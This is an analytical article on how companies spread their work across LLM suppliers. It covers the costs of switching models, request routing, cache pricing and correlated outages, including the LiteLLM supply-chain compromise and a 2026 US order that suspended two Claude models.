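Most companies that build on language models now use several, which should make it easier to leave a supplier they no longer trust or switch to a cheaper one. But many of them do nearly all their work with one model, and replacing a model in a working product often takes weeks.

### Counting models and counting suppliers

Economists call using more than one competing product in the same period multihoming. The most detailed record of it comes from Microsoft's Azure, where Demirer and colleagues could see how much each firm used each model between July 2023 and June 2025. Over that time, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about a quarter to about half.

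Most of these multihoming firms put more than 90% of their use on a single model, though a substantial share gave a second model at least 15%. The effective number used to measure market concentration can also be calculated for a single firm. A 90/10 split has an index of 90² + 10² = 8,200, equivalent to 1.2 equally used models, and an 85/15 split is equivalent to 1.3. The researchers conclude that most of the firms were experimenting rather than matching different models to different tasks.

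The Azure figures show little about whether firms use several suppliers. OpenAI made the only widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm that used a large GPT model for hard questions and a small one for easy questions would count as multihoming, even though it bought both from one maker through one cloud. A firm that upgraded from one GPT model to the next halfway through a month would also count. Conversely, a company that bought GPT from Azure and Claude from Amazon would appear to use only one model.

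Databricks counts model families, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen, which comes closer to counting makers. According to Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), 78% of its customers used at least two families by October 2025, and the share using three or more rose from 36% in July to 59% in October. These figures count any use of a family, however small. Databricks' customers are also probably more likely than most to try several models, because the company sells a platform for running many.

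In November 2026 Databricks also charted how many companies use two, three or four providers, but the chart counts every provider a company has used since 20 July, so the numbers can grow even if habits don't change. Suppose that each week 3% of the companies that have used only one provider try a second and then go straight back. After 15 weeks, 37% of the companies that started with one provider would count as using two, although no more than 3% used two in any one week.

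Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses records of model calls from more than a thousand companies that run Datadog's monitoring software. More than 70% of them used three or more models in early 2026. Over the previous year, the share of companies using OpenAI fell from 75% to 63%, while Google's share rose by 20 percentage points and Anthropic's by 23. Those gains are much larger than OpenAI's loss, so many companies must have added a supplier without dropping another. A second supplier is useful when the first rejects requests. In March 2026, 2% of the calls in Datadog's records failed, and almost a third of those failures occurred because the customer had exceeded a rate limit, a cap on how much a customer can send in a given time.

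Payments are better evidence of a relationship with two suppliers. Of the American businesses on Ramp that paid for any AI in October 2026, at least half paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, but one of the two payments may be for a single $20 subscription.

Companies also combine open-weight and closed models. AI Engineer (2026), which runs a conference for people who build with AI, surveyed engineers and found that 94% used closed models and 45% used open-weight ones. More than 90% of those using open-weight models also used closed ones. Only 5% listed whether a model was open or closed among their top three reasons for choosing it. Quality came first, followed by the ability to work as an agent and then cost.

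Usage by app is harder to interpret. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that four popular apps on OpenRouter each used a mix of models in spring 2025. In the coding apps Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. But users of these apps pick their own models, so the mix would look the same if each user stuck to one favorite.

A company may also use a supplier's tools without building on them. In VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, Marshall found that 75 companies used OpenAI's platform for coordinating agents, and 52 of them made it their main one. Anthropic's platform had 45 users, and 17 made it their main one. A count of suppliers does not distinguish companies that could drop a supplier quickly from those that would have to rebuild their systems.

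### Replacing a model in production

In VentureBeat's October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). A production system is one that customers or employees already depend on.

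Of the companies that switched models, 70% needed a few weeks or more of engineering beyond changing the model, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found that switching took almost no effort. The new model did at least as well as the old one for 55%. The other 45% either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the original model.

These figures may overstate the usual difficulty of switching, because people remember a painful swap more easily than an easy one. They may also understate it, because the 47% excludes any company that tested a new model, found that it broke the application and gave up before putting it into production. The survey didn't cover whether the companies used a gateway or whether the new model was cheaper.

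Whether a swap is worth the trouble depends heavily on how much the application spends on tokens:

months to recover the cost = engineering cost ÷ monthly saving

If two engineers each spend three weeks switching an application to a new model, at $100 an hour, the switch costs $24,000. If the application uses $10,000 of tokens a month and the new model is 40% cheaper, the company saves $4,000 a month and recovers that cost in six months. In that time, the lead among frontier models would change about four times at Tunguz's average of one change every 41 days. With a 20% saving, the size of the price cut that came with Claude Fable 5.2, the company would need a year to recover the cost. An application that uses $500,000 of tokens a month would recover it in under four days with a 40% saving.

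Large applications probably take more work to change, but not 50 times as much. The heaviest spenders therefore have the most to gain from switching relative to the work involved. This matters for competition because the top 1% of businesses on Ramp provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive there. A supplier can keep thousands of small customers through inertia and still lose most of its revenue if a few large ones leave.

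### Why it takes weeks

Engineers write long instructions to make a particular model work as intended. They may add a sentence because the model kept breaking a rule, or an example because it got a date format wrong. A new model may not need the sentence, or may follow it too literally. Datadog estimates that standing instructions, including company policies and guidance on using tools, made up 69% of the input tokens its customers sent in March 2026. Engineers may have to review all of this text when they change models.

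The harness around the model can be an even bigger problem. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-management company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with and that a new one may act differently. He expects the harness to affect results more than the choice among the leading models does, and Box now tests models and harnesses in pairs. In the Databricks benchmark, the same Claude model cost about twice as much per task in one harness as in another, which suggests that the pairing matters, at least for cost.

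Companies that coordinate agents with a model maker's own tools have less control over which models and tools they use together. In VentureBeat's August survey, 28% of respondents said their main concern about this arrangement was inflexibility across models and tools, and 16% said it was lock-in. A quarter still expected a model provider's service to be their main way of controlling agents by the end of 2026.

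Some companies fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, but they can't transfer that training to a different model. PayPal fine-tuned a small, fast model for an agent that helps people shop. This improved accuracy, but not enough, and PayPal later decided to fine-tune less. Ren Zhang, who leads AI products at PayPal, said fine-tuning needs a specialist team, which would have to repeat the work for each new model. Fine-tuning can therefore make switching models more expensive.

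Finally, a company needs to know whether the new model is as good as the old one. If the old model succeeds 90% of the time, testing each model on about 200 cases gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%. Detecting a fall to 87% takes about 1,800 cases per model. Running both models on the same cases reduces the number needed, but the company still has to judge the answers. If a person needs five minutes per answer, 1,800 answers take 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. A company with automatic tests can check them overnight, which may be one reason coding tools change models more easily than other software.

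### Why models on gateways turn over faster

Model use on gateways changes much faster than the survey suggests. On Vercel's gateway, where a model's half-life is six weeks, Cawley reports that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. Datadog's customers also try new models quickly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of them in its first month. But in March 2026, GPT-4o was still the most common model in Datadog's records, used by 22% of the companies. OpenAI had launched it almost two years earlier and had already retired it from ChatGPT.

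Growth can explain much of the difference. New applications usually start on new models, while older ones can keep running on the models they started with. Paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 52-fold between early January and late November 2026, doubling about every eight weeks. At that rate, a model that kept every customer and processed a constant number of tokens would lose half its share every eight weeks. Token share can therefore have a short half-life even when customers rarely switch models.

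Some customers switch quickly. A programmer can pick a different model from a menu and will soon notice if the code gets worse. Companies have more to check before they change a customer-service system that answers thousands of people a day. Fradkin found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its users although Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much and scored higher on a coding benchmark. Fradkin suggested that Claude might be better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, or that coding tools might work better with it. If the tools were the reason, the price difference partly reflected the cost of switching.

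### Consumers

People who pay for a chat app seem to leave easily. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card payments to study American consumers through April 2026, when 2.9% paid for at least one of the four main services, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These services kept between 20% and 45% of their paying customers for a year, a lower share than many other kinds of subscription keep. Switching rose around major model releases. Paying for several services was common, but became less so as each service became able to do more. The researchers take these patterns as evidence that the services are similar and that switching costs are low.

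Retention is a rough measure of switching costs. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, points out that card records leave out free accounts. Someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription may still use the free version every day. The increase in switching when a new model comes out is better evidence about switching costs, because those customers moved their money to a rival.

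According to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, PNC Bank found that AI subscriptions were "getting stickier," which seems to point the other way but is compatible with the other finding. If customers leave at a steady rate, keeping 20% for a year means about 87% renew each month, and keeping 45% means about 94% do. A bank that looks at renewals from one month to the next would therefore see most customers stay. Retention could also have improved from a low level.

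It is less clear whether most people try more than one chatbot. *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With*, from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports a survey of 840 people who had used a dedicated AI platform. Of these, 83% had used ChatGPT, 48% Gemini and 30% Microsoft's Copilot. These percentages add up to 161%, so at least 30% of respondents must have used two or more platforms, and the true figure is probably higher. PYMNTS nevertheless concludes that most people appear to start with one platform and stop there.

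Among people who pay, ChatGPT is the most common second service. Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens* reports that 31% to 48% of each other AI brand's customers in its card data also paid OpenAI, with the highest share among customers of the coding tool Cursor. Time spent in apps is more concentrated than payments or installations. The app-research firm Sensor Tower, cited in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, estimates that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of the time spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026.

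Many people use an assistant because it came with something else. PYMNTS (2026) attributes part of Gemini's reach to Google's ability to promote it through Search and Gmail. It also thinks that Copilot probably gained from its place in Office, and Meta AI from its place in WhatsApp and Facebook. PYMNTS's *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose* uses Copilot as its main example of an assistant that reached people through work, because Microsoft bundled it into its office software and Windows.

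Bundling can lead a user to keep an assistant they like less than a rival. Suppose someone would pay up to $15 a month for the assistant in their office software and up to $25 for a rival that costs $20. The rival would leave them $5 better off, but the bundled assistant leaves them $15 better off because they have already paid for the software, so they keep it. If the bundled assistant were sold separately for $12, it would leave them only $3 better off, and they would choose the rival.

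Defaults can keep people using a product even when the alternative is free. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, paid Google users to try Microsoft's Bing for two weeks, and a third of those who accepted preferred to keep it. When the researchers changed people's default from Google to Bing, many never changed it back. Search engines are simpler products than chatbots, but the result suggests that phone and browser makers will influence which assistant people use when they choose the default.

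Stored memory could make people more loyal to a chat app over time, because an app that remembers a user's job, family and writing style gives more useful answers than a new one without that information. Nordqvist lists saved conversations, files and workflows among the things a customer has to move. A user can easily transfer some of this by asking the old chatbot to write out what it remembers and pasting the text into the new one, but years of conversations and connected files are harder to move.

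So far, memory hasn't stopped large numbers of people from leaving. The retention rates in the card data run to April 2026, and the PYMNTS article on AI toolkits describes a measurable rise in ChatGPT deletions after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of Defense in February. Claude reached first place in the US App Store the same month. But deleting an app is easy to reverse, and most users' histories were still short. The effect of memory may not become visible until people have built up several years of it.

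### How a router chooses

A gateway makes it easy for a person to change models. A router makes the choice separately for each request, usually in four steps:

1. It estimates each model's chance of success, p, on this particular request. A small program trained on past requests can do this by learning which kinds of question each model got right.
2. It estimates each model's bill, c, from the length of the request and the likely length of the answer.
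3. It calculates c + (1 − p) × L, where L is the cost of a failure, and picks the model with the lowest total.
4. It checks the answer, for instance by running tests or asking another model to grade it, and sends the request to a stronger model if the answer looks doubtful.

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.05 per request, a strong one costs $1.53, and a failure costs $20.

| | Cheap model's chance of success | Strong model's chance of success | Expected cost, cheap | Expected cost, strong |
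|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy request | 98% | 99% | $0.45 | $1.73 |
| Hard request | 60% | 85% | $8.05 | $4.53 |

The router should send easy requests to the cheap model and hard ones to the strong model, but it can't be certain which are which. Sending an easy request to the strong model wastes $1.28, while sending a hard one to the cheap model wastes $3.52. The router should therefore use the strong model whenever the estimated chance that a request is hard exceeds 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 3.52), or about 27%.

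Checking answers lets the router correct some of its mistakes. Suppose the cheap model answers 100 mixed requests and gets 80 right. The check catches 15 of the 20 failures and wrongly flags 8 good answers, so the router sends 23 requests to the strong model. The strong model gets those 8 right and fixes 9 of the 15 failures, which leaves 11 failures. The total cost is $5 for the cheap model, about $35 for the strong one and $220 for the failures, or about $2.60 per request.

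Using only the strong model would cost $3.13 per request if it failed 8 times, and using only the cheap one would cost $4.05. Switching to the strong model only when the cheap model's answer looks doubtful is cheapest here, even though the strong model alone makes fewer mistakes. Above about $38 per failure, the strong model alone is cheaper, because the check lets five bad answers through. A buyer with very expensive failures needs a very good check or is better off skipping the cheap model.

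Researchers developed both parts of this method in 2023 and 2024. *FrugalGPT* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) sent each question to a cheap model first, used a small trained program to score the answer, and sent the question to a more expensive model if the score was too low. On three sets of questions, about financial headlines, legal rulings and reading comprehension, this matched the best single model's accuracy while costing 59% to 98% less.

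Isaac Ong and colleagues, in *RouteLLM* (2024), trained a router to choose between GPT-4 and a much cheaper open-weight model before either answers. They trained it on votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) to predict how likely people are to prefer GPT-4's answer, and it uses GPT-4 only when that probability passes a threshold. The best routers reached 95% of GPT-4's performance while cutting costs by more than 85% on a conversation test, 45% on a general knowledge test and 35% on school mathematics. The savings differed because the cheaper model could handle most of the conversations but fewer of the other questions.

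Both studies used short questions and models with very different prices. Companies have recently claimed smaller savings on longer work. In August 2026 Databricks introduced Smart Routing, which picks a model for each coding task, and advertised frontier quality at 30% lower cost per task. The 30% is Databricks' own figure, and a customer's saving would depend on which model they used before.

Choosing a better default model can save more than routing does. GPT-6 Luna matched Claude Opus 5.5 on the Databricks coding benchmark, so a company that needed a model only for that kind of work could save 97% by switching from Opus to Luna. Routing helps when no single model is both cheap and good enough for all of a company's work.

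Other companies use simpler methods. According to Marshall, Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, uses small tuned models for repeated, well-defined jobs, such as matching freelancers to clients, and larger models for open-ended work. Adobe's marketing agent uses a cheap model to select relevant background material and then a larger one to do the work. Tetrate sells an automatic mode that selects a model for each request, and some customers no longer care which one they get. But its co-founder Varun Talwar says Tetrate is not yet "fully there" in knowing which model suits which task. Customers try the automatic mode with one team before making it the default.

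Routers don't remove the work of changing models, because each model in the pool needs prompts and a harness that work with it. A company that routes among five models has five combinations to test, and the router has no record of successes and failures for new models as they arrive. Ong and colleagues found that their routers still worked on a different pair of models without further training, but a large jump in a cheap model's ability would make old estimates of p too low. The router would then keep sending work to the expensive model until someone updated the estimates. A router in a gateway that carries every request also adds a point of failure.

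### Changing models in the middle of a task

An agent that changes models partway through a task loses its cache. The new model has to read the whole history once at the full price, which on OpenRouter averaged nearly 8 times the cached price.

Suppose the agent has T tokens of history and n calls left. The old model charges P per uncached token and P/8 per cached token. The new one charges Q and Q/8. Ignoring the text that each call adds,

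cost of staying = n × T × P/8

cost of switching = T × Q + (n − 1) × T × Q/8 = (n + 7) × T × Q/8

Switching is cheaper when

Q/P < n ÷ (n + 7)

| Calls left | New price must be below this share of the old one | Minimum price cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 42% | 58% |
| 20 | 74% | 26% |
| 56 | 89% | 11% |
| 100 | 93% | 7% |

With 20 calls left in a task, switching to a model that is 20% cheaper would make the rest of the task more expensive. An agent's conversation on OpenRouter averaged 112 turns in October. Halfway through, with 56 calls left, an 11% price cut would be enough to cover the cost of switching.

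The gap between cached and uncached prices is wider for some models. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both charge 20 times as much for uncached input as for cached input, so switching with n calls left saves money only if the new model's price is less than n ÷ (n + 19) of the old model's. Sol costs half as much as Opus, so switching to it saves money only with more than 19 calls left. With 85,000 tokens of history and 20 calls left, the input costs $0.34 on Opus and $0.33 after switching to Sol. The buyer saves one cent but risks Sol misinterpreting work that Opus began.

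Switching to a much cheaper model can save money immediately, even when only one call remains. Luna costs $0.10 per million uncached tokens, while Opus costs $0.20 per million cached tokens. Reading the 85,000 tokens from scratch on Luna therefore costs 0.85 cents, compared with 1.7 cents to re-read them on Opus.

New text and output make switching easier to justify, because a cheaper model saves money on them from the first call. If an average agent request on OpenRouter has 90% of its input cached, and output costs 3.5 times as much as uncached input (the average ratio there), the price cut needed to justify switching with 20 calls left falls from 26% to about 14%. This assumes that the new model is cheaper by the same percentage for every kind of token and needs no more tokens to finish.

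The penalty disappears if the old model would have to reread everything anyway, as when an agent has been idle for longer than its cache lasts or has just replaced its history with a short summary. Many applications also have no cache to lose. In Datadog's records for March 2026, only 28% of calls to models that offer caching read any input from a cache. Agents on OpenRouter used caching far more, so the penalty matters most for long coding tasks.

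Moving to a more expensive model also costs more as the history grows. If Luna gets stuck with 85,000 tokens of history and the task moves to Opus 5.5, storing that text in the new cache alone costs about $0.43, compared with $0.05 for 10,000 tokens. Switching earlier is cheaper, but the router then has less evidence that the cheap model is struggling. Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform engineering at Upwork, told VentureBeat that letting a small model finish what a larger one started would be fine in an open-source coding challenge, but that in a production system Bist would "probably stick to the existing model."

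## Failures that several suppliers share

A company can also keep a second supplier as a backup, but this helps only if the backup is working when its usual one fails. One event can stop several suppliers at once, because rivals often depend on the same gateway, cloud, network company, chip designer and chip factory, and most of the leading model makers are subject to the same government.

### What a backup is worth

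A supplier with 99.5% availability is down for about 44 hours a year. The leading chat apps were close to that level in the summer of 2026. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the companies' own 90-day figures as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai. The Claude API did worse in the spring, with about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April. Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data centers, describes this as substandard for enterprise software.

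Suppose two suppliers each have 99.5% availability and their failures are unrelated. Both are down for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, which is about 13 minutes. If some of the failures hit both suppliers, the answer changes a great deal. Reliability engineers often write the share of failures with a common cause as β. If u is the fraction of time each supplier is down, then

hours both are down = 8,760 × (β × u + ((1 − β) × u)²)

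The first term covers the shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Time per year with both suppliers down |
|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 30% | 13.2 hours |
| All | 43.8 hours |

When a tenth of failures are shared, the buyer loses about 20 times as much as when none are, though only a tenth of what it would lose with a single supplier. Adding a third supplier with the same common causes would save only about 11 minutes more. The buyer would gain more from a backup with fewer shared causes.

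The formula assumes that the buyer switches suppliers instantly. If the 44 hours came as 44 one-hour outages and the buyer's software took five minutes to detect each one and switch, the buyer would lose another 3.7 hours a year.

### Whether the others have room

A backup can be working but full. If a supplier with share s of all traffic fails while the others are using a fraction u of their capacity, the others can handle (1 − s)/u of the total, so

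traffic left unserved = 1 − (1 − s)/u

Suppose a supplier with 40% of traffic fails while the others are running at 80% of capacity. The others were serving 60% of all traffic and can serve at most 75%, so 25% goes unserved.

| Share of the failed supplier | Others at 60% of capacity | Others at 80% | Others at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 40% | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| 55% | 25% | 44% | 50% |

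The bottom row uses Menlo Ventures' estimate of Anthropic's share of enterprise API spending. Anthropic's tokens are expensive, so its share of the computing work could be well below 55%.

The real shortfall would probably be worse than the one in the table. Response times rise steeply as a host approaches its capacity, so customers would notice slower responses before the other suppliers were full. Agents that switch suppliers also lose their caches. If an agent normally reads 90% of its input from the cache, and prices reflect the work involved, its first request to the new supplier takes almost five times as much input processing as usual.

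OpenAI has had a small version of this problem within its own systems. A configuration change sent far more of ChatGPT's web traffic than intended to a small part of its capacity. That part overloaded, and users could not load the site or sign in for about 40 minutes.

Suppliers could prevent shortfalls by keeping more machines idle, but running at 60% of capacity instead of 80% takes a third more machines for the same traffic, and no supplier has much reason to pay for them in case a rival fails. A buyer can reserve capacity with a backup supplier. Otherwise it competes for spare capacity with everyone else who switches to that supplier, and its rate limit there may be far below its normal use.

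### How concentrated the shared layers are

The layers beneath the model makers differ in how concentrated they are, and published figures for them use different units.

| Layer | Largest companies | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Network services | Cloudflare, about 20% | Websites that use it, 2025 |
| Cloud | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2025 |
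| AI chips | Nvidia, over 60% | World's AI computing capacity, early 2026 |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC 71%, Samsung 7% | Contract chipmakers' revenue, third quarter of 2025 |
| National law | American makers, at least 95% | Enterprise spending on model APIs, autumn 2026 |

The cloud figures come from Synergy Research Group, the chip figure from Epoch AI, the manufacturing figures from TrendForce and the last row from Menlo's estimates. The table omits gateways because nobody publishes comparable shares for them.

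The three big clouds add 1,410 points to the HHI for cloud spending. The remaining companies are small, so the market is below the 1,800-point threshold for high concentration. Cloud markets can look more concentrated within one country. For example, Britain's competition authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of British cloud spending. In chip manufacturing, TSMC alone adds about 5,000 points to the HHI.

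A buyer can't tell from a supplier's high share how suddenly a failure would take effect. Websites would fail within minutes if Cloudflare stopped, but the chips already in data centers would keep working if TSMC stopped.

### Gateways

A gateway makes it easy to switch to a backup supplier, but all the buyer's requests then depend on the gateway. A gateway with 99.9% availability is down for nearly 9 hours a year, and two unrelated suppliers are both down for another 13 minutes. The buyer loses about 9 hours in total, almost all of it from the gateway, compared with 44 hours with one supplier and no gateway. A program that can call the suppliers directly when the gateway fails avoids most of the 9 hours.

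Gateways also hold keys to the buyer's accounts with every supplier. In March 2026 attackers exploited this through LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies install on their own computers. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes what LiteLLM's engineers believe happened. Their automated build process ran a security scanner called Trivy without specifying which version to use, and attackers had already compromised Trivy. The compromised version could read the passwords for publishing LiteLLM because the build process made them available to every step.

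On 24 March the attackers used those passwords to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, where programs commonly store API keys. It then sent what it found to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. A company that used five model suppliers through LiteLLM could have lost the keys to all five at once.

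LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI (2026) puts the exposure at 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes (reported in Willison, 2026). Both counts imply roughly 800 to 1,000 downloads a minute, so the accounts disagree mainly about how long the packages were available. PyPI runs the registry, so anyone deciding whether to replace their keys should use its longer period.

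Customers who had fixed their version of LiteLLM avoided the malicious version, as did those using its official container image, which fixes the version for them. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations took the latest version. Many companies also had LiteLLM without choosing it, because other software installed it. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on it directly, 88% of which would have accepted a malicious version. FutureSearch notes that this count excludes packages that depended on LiteLLM through another package.

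LiteLLM told affected users of its gateway software to replace every credential on their machines, and it paused new releases until 30 March. The attack didn't stop any model supplier, so customers could still reach their models directly once they had new keys. But it did affect a contractor that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all used. Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to help train AI models, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. According to OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-written summary, Meta stopped working with Mercor.

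### Clouds and data centers

Amazon's report on its outage of 20 October 2025 attributes it to a fault in the software that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, one of its databases. Two parts of that software interfered with each other and left the database's address in northern Virginia blank, so programs could not find the database there. Many other Amazon services use DynamoDB, and some did not recover until the following afternoon. The outage also took down the AI search service Perplexity.

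Microsoft's and Google's clouds kept working during Amazon's outage. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft disrupted Azure for about eight hours, while Amazon's cloud worked normally. A company that could run on either Amazon or Microsoft would have had a working cloud on both days.

A mistake by an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and Codex on 23 July 2026, each at some point over nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026), which does not name the provider, reports that the provider's system wrongly included extra equipment in routine network maintenance and removed some of the routes that carried traffic in and out of one region. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic elsewhere about an hour after the trouble started. When the network came back, the provider's automatic defenses against floods of hostile traffic switched on in additional regions and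 blocked traffic there too. OpenAI has since been working on spreading its most important services over more regions.

A model maker can also cause such an outage by itself. In another incident, OpenAI made a configuration change that was incompatible with the running version of an internal service. The service could no longer retrieve users' data, and errors spread to ChatGPT, the API and Codex. Buying three products from one maker gives no protection against a fault in a service they share. By 25 July, OpenAI had had four incidents in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026).

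### Three services down on one morning

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within 90 minutes of one another on 3 September 2026. The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
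| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at its computing center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

ChatGPT, claude.ai and Grok all had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes one morning. At the availability that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, unrelated failures would put ChatGPT and claude.ai down together for only about 11 minutes a year, so that morning's overlap was about three years' worth, even without counting Grok.

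This comparison is too simple to show whether the overlap was a coincidence. Outages may be more common on weekday mornings in America, when traffic is heavy and engineers are changing things, which makes overlaps more likely even without a shared fault. People also noticed that morning because it was unusual. Still, the overlap is a rough check on the assumption that 10% of failures are shared. OpenAI's 99.64% uptime implies about 7.8 hours of downtime in 90 days, and the 34-minute overlap is 7% of that. If the failures were unrelated, Claude would have been down for only about 0.6% of ChatGPT's downtime.

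The Claude and Grok failures probably shared a cause. They began seven minutes apart, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologized to its "impacted compute partners" after the Memphis outage. Anthropic, one of its customers, rents Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Anthropic's total computing bill averaged about $1.9 billion a month in the second quarter. The bill had presumably grown by September, but at that price Colossus 1 must supply a substantial part of Anthropic's capacity. Neither company has confirmed the connection.

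OpenAI's failure looks separate, since the company blamed its own routing and the failure started more than an hour later. Users of Google's Gemini also complained that morning, although Google reported no incident. According to Info-Tech, complaints rose most sharply from 14:45 to 15:15 UTC, almost exactly when ChatGPT was down. Users of other services may have switched to Gemini and overloaded it, or people may have blamed the wrong service.

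Ticong (2026) observes in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching models does little good when several services fail at once. That was largely true for people using chat apps. But the components that OpenAI listed as affected belonged to ChatGPT and Codex, so a business program that switched automatically from the Claude API to OpenAI's API may have kept running. Neither Xinhua nor CircleID mentions failures at the many hosts of open-weight models or in Amazon's version of Claude.

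### Network services

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and delivering pages quickly. On 18 November 2025, a change to permissions in one of its databases doubled the size of a file that its software uses to detect bots. The file became too large for the software, which crashed on machines around the world. Cloudflare reported that the trouble began at 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was back to normal by 17:06.

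A failure at Cloudflare made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users, although nothing was wrong with either model. This is a clearer case of a shared failure than the one in September, because Cloudflare identified the cause. Users also had trouble finding out which services were down. IsDown's *Outage in Ookla* (2025) records that Downdetector, a site where people report outages, failed because it also used Cloudflare.

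Shared dependencies can be hard to see from a list of suppliers. When Google's cloud failed on 12 June 2025, part of Cloudflare failed too, because one of its storage services relied on an outside cloud company. OpenAI reported login problems the same day. A buyer with one supplier on Google's cloud and another on Cloudflare would have thought the two were separate.

Outages at Cloudflare and the cloud providers mostly last hours. Customers who can wait, such as a company labeling documents overnight, lose little, but a phone service that runs on a model loses every call during the outage.

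### Chips and the factories that make them

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon design most of the rest. Anthropic runs Claude on all three companies' chips, which gives it some protection against a fault in one design or a shortage of one product. This doesn't protect it against a manufacturing failure at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the main AI chips for all three. TSMC buys its most advanced chip-printing machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only company that makes them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need.

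A failure at this level takes effect over months. Existing machines would keep answering requests, but hosts could not buy more. As demand grew, the suppliers would use up their spare capacity, so the failure of any one of them would leave more traffic unserved in the formula above. The availability arithmetic would not reflect this loss of spare capacity, since every service could still be working.

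Past disruptions have been short. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC said more than 70% of its equipment was working again within ten hours. A blockade of Taiwan or a war there could last much longer, and buyers could not avoid the effects by choosing a different model maker.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company could comply only by turning off both models for every customer.

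The Commerce Department used its export powers in a way that Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls the first known in America. Officials acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safety controls on Mythos, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac. Anthropic replied that the government had shown it only a narrow technique, which found minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without such a technique.

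The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The models had been unavailable for about 19 days, or 456 hours. A supplier with 99.5% availability would take more than ten years to build up that much downtime.

Customers could easily fall back on Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, which stayed available (Fortune, 2026). There is no good count of what customers did, but Anthropic still took more than 60% of spending on Vercel's gateway in June, which suggests that most of its customers there stayed with another Claude model. Fable 5 had taken the top place on Epoch's index only that month, so few companies can have built much around it. The same order would have done more harm a year after the launch, when products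 that customers relied on could have required the model.

If Anthropic was right that other companies' models had the same weakness, the government had equal grounds to withdraw those too. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases by leading makers. An American order covering Menlo's top three makers would affect at least 95% of companies' API spending. Buyers could turn to Chinese open-weight models, but China's government could restrict future releases.

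The next table compares four backups for a buyer who normally uses Anthropic's newest model through Anthropic's own API. Most of the answers are inferences from which services each event affected.

| Backup | Claude outage, September 2026 | Cloudflare outage, November 2025 | US order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model through Amazon | Probably works | Probably works | Fails |
| Older Claude model from Anthropic | Probably fails | Probably fails | Works |
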